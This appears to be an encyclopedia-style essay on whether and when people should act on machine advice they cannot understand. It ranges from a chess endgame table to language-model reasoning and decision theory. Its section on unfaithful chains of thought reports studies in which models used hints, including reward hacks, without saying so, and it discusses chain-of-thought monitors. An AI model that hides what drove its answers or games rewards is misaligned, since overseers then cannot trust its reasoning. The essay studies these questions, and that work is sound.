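# Acting on machine advice that people cannot understand in time

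## The problem and its first statements

Machine advice is hard to use well when people must decide before anyone can follow the reasoning behind it. They can act on the advice without knowing why it is right, or set it aside and decide alone. Mathematicians, novelists and psychologists described this difficulty decades before computers could hold a conversation. One of the clearest early cases comes from chess.

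At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program that played a single chess ending, king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can force a win from almost every position. The program defended with the rook. It looked up each move in a table that gave the best move for about four million positions, and did no reasoning during play. Michie and Johnston (1984) report in *The Creative Computer* that two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried many times to beat it and always failed, although every position they faced was winning for them.

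Thompson had built the table backwards. *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) gives the method as Thompson explained it. The method starts by listing every legal position and marking those in which one side is already mated. It takes back one move from each to find the positions with mate in one. It then finds the positions in which every legal move leads to a marked position, and continues in this way until there is nothing left to mark. Anyone can follow this procedure, but it doesn't explain any of the moves. *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992) counts about 2.1 million entries, each with a value for either side to move, which accounts for the four million. The longest forced win takes 31 moves.

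The table's moves looked wrong because chess players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending. The table separated them repeatedly, because some narrow line of play delayed defeat a little longer that way. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy, but the only answer available was "It's in the table." Walter Browne, a grandmaster and many-time United States champion, also failed to win within the allotted 50 moves. He studied the ending for a week and then won a second game in exactly 50 moves.

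Experts had thought the ending easy because, according to Jansen, it is easy against people. In 24 games between masters, the player with the queen and the player with the rook made errors of about the same average size, so the win took about as many moves as it would have with perfect play. The table's moves were not beyond human understanding, but working them out could take longer than a tournament clock allows. Friedel once set the problem to the 14-year-old Peter Leko, who failed, worked out a winning method in bed that night and played it without a mistake the next morning.

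In Toronto the table was used as an opponent. If it advised the player with the queen instead, it would give the quickest winning move in any position but no reason for it.

### Understanding, checking and relying

A person who receives advice from a machine can try to understand the reasoning behind it, check it, or rely on it. Understanding the reasoning means being able to say why the advice is right and to notice if a step fails. Checking the advice means testing whether it is right, which is sometimes possible without knowing how the machine found it. Relying on the advice means acting on it.

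Finding a square root takes some work, but squaring a number is easy, as Michie and Johnston point out. If a machine gives 31 as the square root of 961, anyone can check the answer by multiplying 31 by 31, without knowing the machine's method. Moves suggested by Thompson's table are harder to check. Leaving aside the trivial positions, more than half of the won positions are 19 or more moves from the end, so a player at the board cannot test a suggested move by calculation, though the player can still rely on it.

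Overreliance is following wrong advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, which also covers handing a task to a machine when one should not. The paper stresses that the word describes an action, not an attitude. A programmer who accepts machine-written code with a security hole has overrelied, however little the programmer trusts the tool. People do rely on tools they distrust, to save time or effort. The opposite failure, underreliance, is ignoring correct advice.

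Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion instead of searching for information oneself. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, called the machine's cue "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, names automation bias and requires suppliers to deliver high-risk systems in a form that lets human overseers stay aware of it.

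Overreliance can occur without automation bias. Someone may search hard for contrary evidence, find none in the time available, and follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Telling people to look harder may help against the bias, but it helps much less when someone has already looked and cannot understand the evidence.

### Criticism that comes too late

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the difficulty in general terms in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), well before Thompson built his table. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He rejected a common reassurance of the time, that people can always step in and change a machine's course because nothing comes out of it that they did not put in. As evidence, he pointed to checkers programs that learned from the record of past games and, after 10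 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them.

His argument holds even if people can eventually understand every machine they are able to build, which he grants may be the case. Because machines act much faster than people, understanding what a machine did may take years or even generations longer than the task itself. People cannot criticise the machine's actions until they understand them, so their criticism may come too late to change anything. To prevent disaster, human understanding therefore has to keep pace with the machine's performance. This is true even if the machine is no more intelligent than its owner, because its speed alone is enough to cause the problem.

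Wiener also denied that an off switch solves the problem. People steer by feedback, and someone who can stop a machine may lack the information to know when they should. He compared this to ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they no longer sense the position of their bodies. He also gave the example of a bottle factory with a program that maximises output. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

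The example is weaker than the argument it supports, because the owner could have avoided ruin by counting the bottles in the warehouse, without understanding the program. People can sometimes criticize what a machine does before they understand it, by checking the results, if those are visible early and can still be reversed. A checkers player who loses to a machine, for example, can start a new game. The argument is strongest when the machine acts fast and its effects are hidden and irreversible. This describes the case that worried Wiener most, a learning machine that decides when to press the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine would have to learn from war games because it could not learn from real wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the expense of national survival.

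### The hand on the brake

Four years later the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, in *Summa Technologiae*, a treatise on the future of technology, asked what would happen if people did keep the ability to switch the machine off. At first he was quite relaxed about machines that nobody understands. Such a machine is a black box, meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between. A man can jump over a ditch without being able to write down the mechanics of the jump. If a box really performed like a mind with an IQ of 10,000, Lem wondered why anyone should care that they didn't understand it.

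His doubts begin when the box runs a national economy. Suppose it calculates that population growth will soon lower the standard of living, and it has data on an otherwise harmless chemical that reduces fertility. The efficient plan is to put the chemical in the drinking water secretly, since people who knew would drink from wells. To guard against such plans, the designers make the box publish every planned change and give a human advisory body a safety brake. The advisers easily stop this plan, but in the great majority of cases they will not know whether to pull the brake. If they pull it too often, they undo the regulation the box was meant to provide, and society falls into chaos.

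Let *p* be the probability that a plan is harmful, *H* the damage it would then do, and *B* the benefit that society loses if the advisers stop a good plan. The advisers should stop a plan when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. But if they cannot tell one plan from another, their estimates of all three quantities are the same for every plan. Under this rule they would stop either every plan or none, so their review would serve no purpose.

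In Lem's next example, full disclosure does not help the advisers. The box detects that the use of a drug against tooth decay goes together with slower population growth, and it reports this. The advisers test the drug on animals and find no effect on fertility. But the drug causes a genetic mutation that lowers fertility only in combination with a second mutation, which comes from a baldness remedy that animals do not take. The box could not have reported this, because it has no information about genes and has only exploited a correlation. Lem admitted that the example was crude, and he plainly constructed it so that the test would miss the effect, so it is not evidence of how often real tests miss. It does count against the idea that a duty to disclose would be enough, since a machine that works by correlation may have no reasons to disclose.

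By the 1980s, people in process plants and on flight decks were supervising automatic systems that they could override. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what was left for operators to do once a computer controlled the process. Mostly they had to watch the computer and take over if it failed, even though the company had installed it because it did the job better than they did. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". A computer makes a fully specified decision faster than a person, taking more variables into account and applying more exact criteria. An operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can at most judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor for the original job, it is hard to see why it should determine what is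 acceptable.

Limited attention, fading skills and the work of checking made the problem worse. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who takes over after months of watching may be a beginner again just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

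She argued that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make those decisions by methods, and at a rate, that people can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the point where the disagreement starts. She ruled out human intervention for failures that develop within seconds. These failures need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

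Bainbridge argued mostly from known human weaknesses and offered few measurements of her own. Her word "impossible" also seems too strong outside the case she had in mind, checking the computer's decisions against its rules. An operator who could never reproduce a calculation may still see that a pressure has left its safe range. She considered displays that would help with this, but objected that a computer that can work out the safe range can also monitor the pressure. The operator would still need a way to tell whether the computer is working.

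### The human window

Donald Michie, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research in Britain, and his co-author Rory Johnston wanted the same remedy on a much larger scale. They drew their general lesson from Thompson's table. A program can solve a problem mainly by memory or mainly by calculation. The table is nearly all memory, so if a player asks why a move is right, the only answer is the entry itself, which is too little. A program that searches ahead through possible moves and replies is nearly all calculation. It can print its complete grounds, but they form a tree of a million or a hundred million positions, which nobody could read. Michie and Johnston compare this to the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators made more mistakes under a flood of alarms and print-outs.

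Michie and Johnston called the narrow band in between, where both the amount of memory and the amount of calculation are on a human scale, the human window. A program's place on this scale is separate from how well it performs. Designers cannot move a program into the window by adding a friendlier display, which Michie and Johnston compare to handing out telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower. The program has to hold its knowledge as concepts that people already use.

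In one story, two supervisors are in charge of an automatic system, in a factory or in air defence, that does something equivalent to separating the king and rook in chess. They cannot tell whether this is a brilliant move or a malfunction, and the system can only repeat its output. Michie and Johnston therefore demanded that a system's decisions be "not only scrutable but refutable". People must be able to see the grounds for a decision and show when those grounds are bad. An officer warned of twenty incoming missiles must be able to ask what the warning is based on before launching anything in return.

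The two authors said openly that designers would have to give up performance to meet this demand. They thought this loss acceptable because machines keep getting cheaper and people do not. The demand applies where a problem is so hard that a person and a machine must work on it together, and where lives or the running of an economy depend on the answer. A scheduling program that does better than a human manager can stay a black box.

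Michie and Johnston also set out the opposing view, which they called technomorphic. Machines memorize and calculate far more easily than brains do, so the best method for one will differ from the best method for the other. On this view, a programmer has no reason to copy a chess champion's inability to hold a million positions in mind. Michie and Johnston agreed that this is right about the efficient use of machines, but replied that efficiency is not the only thing that matters.

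The strength of this reply depends on how much performance people would have to give up, and here the chess table poses a difficulty for its critics. Its defence held against masters partly because it broke the rule about keeping the king and rook together. A program limited to the masters' concepts would have obeyed the rule and probably lost sooner. Where a machine's advantage comes from outside the human window, moving the machine inside may remove the advantage. Leko's night of thought is some evidence for the other side, since it suggests that people can sometimes widen the window, given time.

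Michie and Johnston also overestimated the harm that opacity would do. They had little doubt that the machines of the 1990s would become unusable if designers carried on as before. Designers largely did, and people used the machines. One of Michie and Johnston's own examples points to a different danger, underreliance. A program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain could have saved lives, but it gave no explanations, and the doctors involved used it only under pressure from higher authority. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) recounts how Michie later sorted machine-learning systems by whether they can pass on what they have learned. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found that explanations outside the window left people worse off than if they had learned alone.

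### Two questions

If Berliner had been allowed to consult the table while playing the queen's side, he would have had overwhelming reason to follow it. He knew how Thompson had made it and what it was designed to achieve, and the worst that could happen was a lost game. One question is whether it can also be rational to rely on advice one does not understand when the adviser has a shorter track record or unknown aims, or when its mistakes would do more harm. Another, which only observation can answer, is whether people who receive a mixture of good and bad advice under time pressure actually follow the good and reject the bad.

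Whether people should follow such advice and whether they will are separate questions. Suppose an adviser is right 95 times in 100, and a person who cannot tell its good advice from its bad would be right 70 times alone. Always following the advice would produce five errors, all of them cases of overreliance, while deciding alone would produce 30. A count of overreliance therefore does not show that a policy of relying on the adviser was irrational. Even if the policy is proved rational, a chess master may still refuse to play a move from an endgame table that looks like a blunder, such as one that separates king and queen.

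## How much machines reason and how much of it people can read

Language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. The strongest ones in 2026 can produce more reasons than anyone has time to read, whereas Thompson's chess table could give none for its moves.

Most of these models write out some working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) gives the usual explanation of why this helps, that a model can split a problem into smaller ones and spend longer on some than on others. A model writes one token at a time. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. To choose each token, the model puts all the text so far through billions of numerical operations, then adds the token and repeats the process. The chain works like scratch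 paper because later steps can use what was written in earlier ones.

The scratch paper records only part of the computation. It shows each token but not the operations that produced it, and a model can answer an easy sum without writing any working. Users don't always see the scratch paper. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary instead.

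Long chains of reasoning come largely from reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The reward depends on the answer, so it does not by itself favour reasoning that is complete or that a person can follow.

A chain of reasoning may be too long to read before the decision is due. It may be illegible, so that even someone who reads all of it cannot follow it. It may also be unfaithful, which means it reads well but omits or misstates what produced the answer. More time helps with length and sometimes with illegibility, but an unfaithful chain can mislead even a reader with unlimited time.

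### Too long

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models, tested DeepSeek-R1-0528 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and reported the results in the model card (2025). The model used an average of 23,000 tokens per question and answered 87.5 per cent of them correctly, up from 12,000 tokens and 70 per cent for the previous version. A person reading at 240 words a minute, a fair speed for ordinary prose, would need 72 minutes to read 23,000 tokens (about 17,250 words). Contestants get three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. Reading the model's working for one problem would therefore take at least six times as long as a contestant has to solve it, because people read algebra more slowly than prose.

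These chains came from one model working alone on a school problem. In September 2026 OpenAI set thousands of copies of a much stronger model to work together on an open question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question was whether speeds in a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer in 2000. The copies proved that speeds can grow in this way under a smooth outside force.

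OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. Each copy worked as an agent, acting on its own with tools to run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Agents could send messages within their group. Staff gave the groups different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems and gave them that result to build on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

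Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours work a total of 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. This figure is rough because many agents joined partway, and there is no good reason to treat an agent's hour as equal to a mathematician's. The amount of text is a better guide to how hard it is for people to keep up. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or about 97.5 billion words. One person reading at 240 words a minute would need 6.8 million hours, or about 3,400 working years, to read it all.

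Hiring more readers would hardly help. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost of the computation at $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices. That is at most $1.50 for each hour it would take to read the output. Ten thousand people working full-time could read it in about 17 weeks, but each would have read only one ten-thousandth of it, and someone would still have to put the parts together.

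Nobody needs to read everything the agents wrote. Much of it presumably records failed attempts, and a person can see why a theorem is true without following every one. OpenAI published a 166-page manuscript, which at about 800 tokens a page is roughly a millionth of the agents' text. If the manuscript had been clear, its length would have been a minor obstacle for specialists.

### The wait for understanding

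On 22 September, two weeks after OpenAI published the manuscript, mathematicians told NPR they had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it very hard to extract any human understanding from the proof. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research. He complained that it did not explain which parts were important, which were routine, or how its ideas connected to other work.

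Few of them thought it was wrong. OpenAI had also produced a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Writing and verifying that version had taken 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the day of publication that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

Specialists were still working to understand the proof after two weeks (336 hours), nearly four times as long as the agents took to find it. Wiener warned of this kind of delay. How much longer it lasted for this proof is not on record.

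Some of the difficulty came from haste and bad writing rather than the depth of the ideas. Gómez-Serrano expected that the proof could help his field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, were in a similar position with their own results on related equations. They had used language models heavily, and a computer had verified their proof for one of these equations on 22 August. More than two weeks later, they published it in a form that still embarrassed them. Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI's announcement had forced them to rush, though the introduction at least had all the key ideas. He and Alpöge had directed the work themselves, so the delay does not affect only outsiders.

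In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain why the problem is new by separating two notions of proof. In the logical sense, a proof is a series of valid steps that a mechanical procedure can check. In the intelligible sense, it conveys ideas that show mathematicians why the statement is true and that they can use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. A machine can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI has given an answer, and that a real solution also needs an intelligible proof. This seems right about what mathematicians want, but someone who only has to decide whether to act on a theorem may need only the answer.

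Understanding also comes in degrees. In November the mathematician Tao (2026) listed three new AI-assisted proofs in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ordered by how far people had digested them. The first, by Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu, was a readable proof that a flow without viscosity can break down even with no outside force. A second paper, by Buckmaster and Alpöge, extended this to the Navier–Stokes equations. Tao called it technically readable and its general strategy broadly clear, but thought it still needed to be written up properly. The least digested was Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers, which existed only as Lean code.

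That code is about 17 million lines long, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). At one line a second, a person would need about 4,700 hours to look at it all, which is well over two working years. The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proves the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge had said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days after the release he admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was 60,000. He had let the proof grow for fun and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. The length of a machine's argument is therefore a poor measure of how hard its ideas are, though it does show how much a person would have to read at the time.

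On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by hand over many years. Torres reports that readers using AI models found apparent problems in it within hours. An argument can be right or wrong whether or not people can read it.

People would fall behind on even readable arguments if machines produced enough of them. OpenAI released 372 mathematical papers in October 2026. An expert who absorbed one a week would need more than seven years to get through them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) had no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the papers' ideas, if and when they understood them.

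These cases from mathematics make the problem look worse than it usually is for advice, because research at the frontier is about as hard as reasoning gets, while the grounds for most advice would fit on a page. But the mathematicians also had advantages. They were among the best readers in the world and highly motivated, a computer had already ruled out mistakes in the logic, and nobody had to act by a deadline. A hospital doctor or a duty officer who gets a long argument from a machine usually has none of these advantages.

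### Illegible

Readers of the Navier–Stokes paper struggled with a finished text. The reasoning behind a model's answer can be much harder to follow. For example, R1-Zero, an early DeepSeek model trained by reinforcement learning alone, mixed languages within a single chain of reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 reasoning models. Except for Anthropic's Claude models, they often produced passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then returned to readable prose for the final answer. A user who sees only the answer could not tell that some of the reasoning before it was unreadable.

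When Jose made a model answer from only the legible parts of its chain of thought, its accuracy fell by 53 per cent, so the model was apparently doing some of its work in the illegible parts. But when Jose had models attempt the same question repeatedly, the more legible attempts were no more or less likely to be correct. Illegible text may therefore be useful to a model without being necessary, and a reader cannot judge whether an answer is right by how legible the reasoning is.

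Legibility was also worse on harder questions, which is a problem because people mostly seek advice on questions they find hard. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced most of them, so the exact rates may no longer hold. Training that rewards only the answer still pushes models toward less legible reasoning.

### Unfaithful

To find out whether a chain leaves something out, a researcher needs to know from another source what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used hints to do this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints were remarks that a professor favoured that answer, and others were hidden in data attached to the question. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint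 had very probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the chain mentioned the hint.

When a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The remaining chains gave some other justification. They also tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned the hint, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of an honest one. In a further experiment, the team trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent.

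Suppose a doctor asks a model for a second opinion, and the patient's file contains a colleague's guess at the diagnosis. The model adopts the guess and, in its chain of thought, argues for it from the symptoms. The doctor now believes that two advisers reached the diagnosis independently, when only the colleague did. The chain of thought may contain no false statements, and a careful reader would find no faulty step.

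The experiment shows only so much, however, because a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. It can just pick the answer that the professor favours. A 200-step calculation is harder to do without writing, because later steps need the earlier results. Chains of thought are probably more informative about long calculations than about why a model leaned one way on a question of judgement. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* draws a similarly mixed conclusion from earlier work, that models sometimes leave their true reasoning out of the chain and sometimes include it.

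In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how well a second model could tell what a first model was doing, for instance whether it was cheating at a task. The second model did much better when it could read the first model's chain of thought than when it saw only the first model's actions and final answers. Longer chains generally made the second model's task easier, but they make the same task harder for a person with 12 minutes. That is a good reason to have a machine do the reading, though the person then depends on a second machine's account of the first.

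### What a summary can restore

Summaries help most with length. A 300-word summary of the 17,250-word chain in the examination example takes little over a minute to read. A summary can also put garbled reasoning into ordinary language if the program writing it can follow the original. It can also state the assumptions behind a recommendation, some of which the reader may be able to judge better than the machine. For example, if a summary says that a proposed treatment assumes the patient takes no blood thinners, a doctor who knows the patient takes them can object at once.

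OpenAI's staff used summaries of this kind during the Navier–Stokes run. They had Codex, the company's coding tool, collect the most useful insights from each group of agents, then passed these on to other groups. The summaries were evidently enough to steer the search.

A summary can easily leave out a mistake. Suppose a chain of reasoning has 200 steps, one of which is wrong, and the summary mentions ten. If the summariser picks the ten at random, it has a 5 per cent chance of including the wrong one. A summariser that picks the most important steps may do better, and one that could recognise the wrong step would report it as an error. A reader who cannot find the wrong step from the summary has understood at most a small part of the reasoning.

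A summary of an unfaithful chain leaves out whatever the chain leaves out. In the doctor's case, a summary of the argument from symptoms will omit the colleague's guess, because the argument never mentions it. If the summarising program is also given the patient's file, it can report the guess, but the file doesn't show that the guess determined the doctor's conclusion. The summary may also omit things that the chain includes.

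How much a summary conveys depends on the reader too. Tao describes the strategy of the unforced Navier–Stokes proof in one sentence, as numerically building an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then using established methods to turn it into an exact one. Specialists get a lot from this because they had expected a proof to take that path. He could report only a first impression of the Riemann proof, that it seems to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory and geometry. An expert can learn from this where to look, but very little about why the theorem is true. Michie and Johnston's objection to friendlier displays applies here, since shortening an argument does not translate it into ideas that people already have.

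None of these measurements involved a person making a decision. Chen and colleagues counted how often chains mentioned a hint, but did not test whether a doctor would notice the mention or care about it. Jose graded the text but did not observe anyone trying to use it. A person given a short, clear and faithful explanation may still skip it, or may find it so persuasive that they accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have doubted. Another may do well without reading anything. The student with 12 minutes cannot read 72 minutes of working, but the model that produced it answers seven questions in eight correctly.

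## When it is rational to follow advice one does not understand

Suppose a ship's officer must pass a shoal, and the water is deep enough on only one side. A machine recommends port. The officer cannot follow its reasoning and would have gone to starboard. On past passages the machine has picked the safe side 95 per cent of the time, and the officer 80 per cent. Suppose also that any wrong recommendation from the machine would be a mistake, not a deliberate attempt to run the ship aground.

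If their errors are independent, meaning that neither is more likely to err when the other does, then in 100 typical passages both are right in 76, both are wrong in 1, only the machine is right in 19, and only the officer is right in 4. The machine is therefore right in 19 of the 23 passages where they disagree, or about 83 per cent. This is lower than its overall 95 per cent because disagreement is some evidence against the machine. But the officer is right in only about 17 per cent of those passages.

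If *a* is the adviser's accuracy and *p* is the person's, then when they disagree, the odds that the adviser, not the person, is right are *a*(1 − *p*) to (1 − *a*)*p*. These odds favour the adviser whenever *a* is greater than *p*. The formula has no term for understanding, which helps only if it changes the numbers, for instance by letting the person recognise some of the adviser's mistakes.

The officer also has to consider how bad each mistake would be. Let *G* be the gain from following the machine when it is right, and *L* the loss from following it when it is wrong, both compared with the officer's own choice. Following is worthwhile if 0.19*G* is greater than 0.04*L*, or *L* is less than 4.75 times *G*. Suppose the machine advises turning to port, where the danger is rock, and the officer would turn to starboard, where the danger is sand. If hitting the rock would be three times as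 bad as running onto the sand, the officer should follow the machine. If it would be ten times as bad, the officer should turn to starboard, even though the machine is probably right.

### Checking against the clock

The officer might check the advice first, perhaps by taking another depth reading. A check is worth making if the chance of an error, times the share of errors the check catches, times the loss avoided by catching one, is greater than the loss from the delay. If the chance of an error is 0.17, the check catches 40 per cent of errors, and catching one avoids a loss of 100 units, the check is worth 0.17 × 0.4 × 100, or about 7 units. If each minute of delay adds a loss of one unit, the check is worthwhile only if it takes less than about seven minutes.

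This assumes that the check never raises a false alarm. If it also rejects 5 per cent of good advice, and each such rejection loses 100 units, false alarms reduce the check's value by about 4 units on average, to less than 3. When the officer and the machine agree, the chance that both are wrong is only 1 in 77, so even a check without false alarms is worth only about half a unit. A person with time for only a few checks should therefore use them mainly on disagreements.

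The harm from delay rarely grows at a steady rate. Waiting may do almost no harm until the current is about to carry a ship onto a shoal, when any further delay may wreck it. A check that finishes after that point is useless, however accurate it is. Working out whether to check also takes time, which is a reason to do it before the voyage.

### Shared errors, unfamiliar cases and safe defaults

The machine and the officer might make the same mistakes, for example because they use the same faulty chart. The table keeps their accuracies at 95 and 80 per cent and varies only how often both are wrong.

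| Passages in 100 where both are wrong | Chance the machine is right when they disagree | Chance both are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% |
| 1 (independent errors) | 83% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 89% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 100% | 5.9% |

Shared errors strengthen the case for following the machine in a disagreement, because the officer would have avoided fewer of the machine's mistakes. But they make agreement less reassuring. In the last row, the officer agrees with the machine every time it is wrong, so when they agree, the machine is wrong slightly more often than its usual 5 per cent.

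A second machine helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. If two independent machines, each right 95 per cent of the time, both recommend port, the odds against the officer rise from 4.75 to about 90. If the second machine copies the first, the odds stay at 4.75. Goldman (2001) showed in *Experts* that a second opinion adds evidence only if the second adviser is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. His example of agreement that adds no evidence is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Two copies of one language model may come close to this case.

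The calculation is less reliable when the case is unlike those in the track record. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software included modules that had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket followed a different flight path, and its horizontal velocity was too large for the 16-bit number in which the software tried to store it.

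Suppose that in unfamiliar waters the machine is right only 70 per cent of the time, while the officer is still right 80 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the machine then has only a 37 per cent chance of being right, and the officer should overrule it. Often the officer won't know whether the waters count as unfamiliar. If one passage in five is through unfamiliar waters, the machine is still more likely to be right when they disagree, but following it is worthwhile only if *L* is less than 2.25 times *G*. If the two mistakes are equally bad, following remains worthwhile until the chance of an unfamiliar case passes 60 per cent. These figures favour the officer, because they assume the officer is just as accurate in unfamiliar waters, when people also do worse in unfamiliar cases.

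When there is a safe default, it can be right to follow neither the machine nor one's own judgement. Suppose the officer can anchor until daylight. Compared with anchoring, a safe passage now gains 10 units and running aground loses 100, so the officer should attempt a passage only if its chance of success is above 91 per cent. When the machine and the officer agree, they are right about 99 per cent of the time, so the officer should go. When they disagree, following the machine loses about 9 units on average and following the officer's own choice loses about 81, so the officer should anchor. This holds only if waiting is safe. The advisory body in Lem's story also had a brake, but every use of it did some damage.

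### Deciding in advance

An officer who accepts all this may still want to follow the machine in general but overrule it when it seems clearly wrong. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued against doing this with expert advice on shares. According to Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Raz held that people who do not let such advice replace their own reasoning will have a worse record overall.

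In the officer's case, always following the machine gives 5 errors in 100 passages. Overruling it in a random half of the 23 disagreements raises this to 12.5 on average. If wrongly overruling the machine is as bad as wrongly following it, overruling helps only when the officer is right in more than half of the cases chosen. Across all disagreements, the officer is right in about one in six. The officer's conviction is a poor guide to which cases to choose, because starboard also looked right in the 19 passages where it was wrong.

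The strength of the conviction may be a better guide. Suppose the officer was right in 99 per cent of the logged cases where the officer felt certain, while the machine's accuracy in those cases was still 95 per cent. When the two disagree in such a case, the machine has only a 16 per cent chance of being right, and the officer should overrule it. This exception can go into the rule beforehand because someone can test it against the log. Someone who feels certain at the wheel but has never compared that feeling with the results has no such evidence.

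Following a rule chosen in advance can be rational even when judging each case afresh would not be. People can make the rule when they have time to study many past cases, then apply it in seconds. Pilots have such a rule for collision warnings. A rule will sometimes require an action that turns out badly, and obeying it then is open to criticism if the person can recognise the case as an exception. If the person can't tell it from cases in which the rule is right, disobeying in this case means disobeying in those as well.

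### Whether advice should replace one's own reasons

Zagzebski extended Raz's argument from action to belief. On her account, when I judge carefully that someone is more likely than I am to form a true belief on some question, that person's belief should replace my own reasons rather than simply be added to them. Philosophers call this pre-emption. The authority need not be a person, and Zagzebski mentions satellite navigation as an example.

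Arnon Keren accepts pre-emption but objected to defending it with the argument about shares. An investor can only sell or not sell, but someone forming a belief can also suspend judgement, which avoids a false belief but may mean missing a true one. Keren thought suspending judgement was better in at least some cases where one disagrees with the expert. Zagzebski replied that the expert has the same three options, so one gets the best record by believing when the expert says to believe and suspending judgement when the expert does. She granted that someone who cares more about avoiding falsehood than finding truth could reasonably suspend judgement more often.

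In the shoal case, if port and starboard are the only options and the possible mistakes are equally bad, an officer who replaces their own reasons and one who weighs them correctly will both follow the machine. The two views lead to different choices when the officer can also anchor. An officer whose own reasons no longer count will be 95 per cent confident in the machine, above the 91 per cent needed, and will attempt the passage. An officer who counts the disagreement as evidence will be 83 per cent confident and will anchor, which is the better choice. Zagzebski's reply does not remove the difficulty, because a machine with no information about the officer's doubt cannot take it into account when recommending whether to anchor. If the officer tells the machine about the doubt, and it has data on how often the officer is right, it can do the weighing itself and the case for pre-emption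 is restored.

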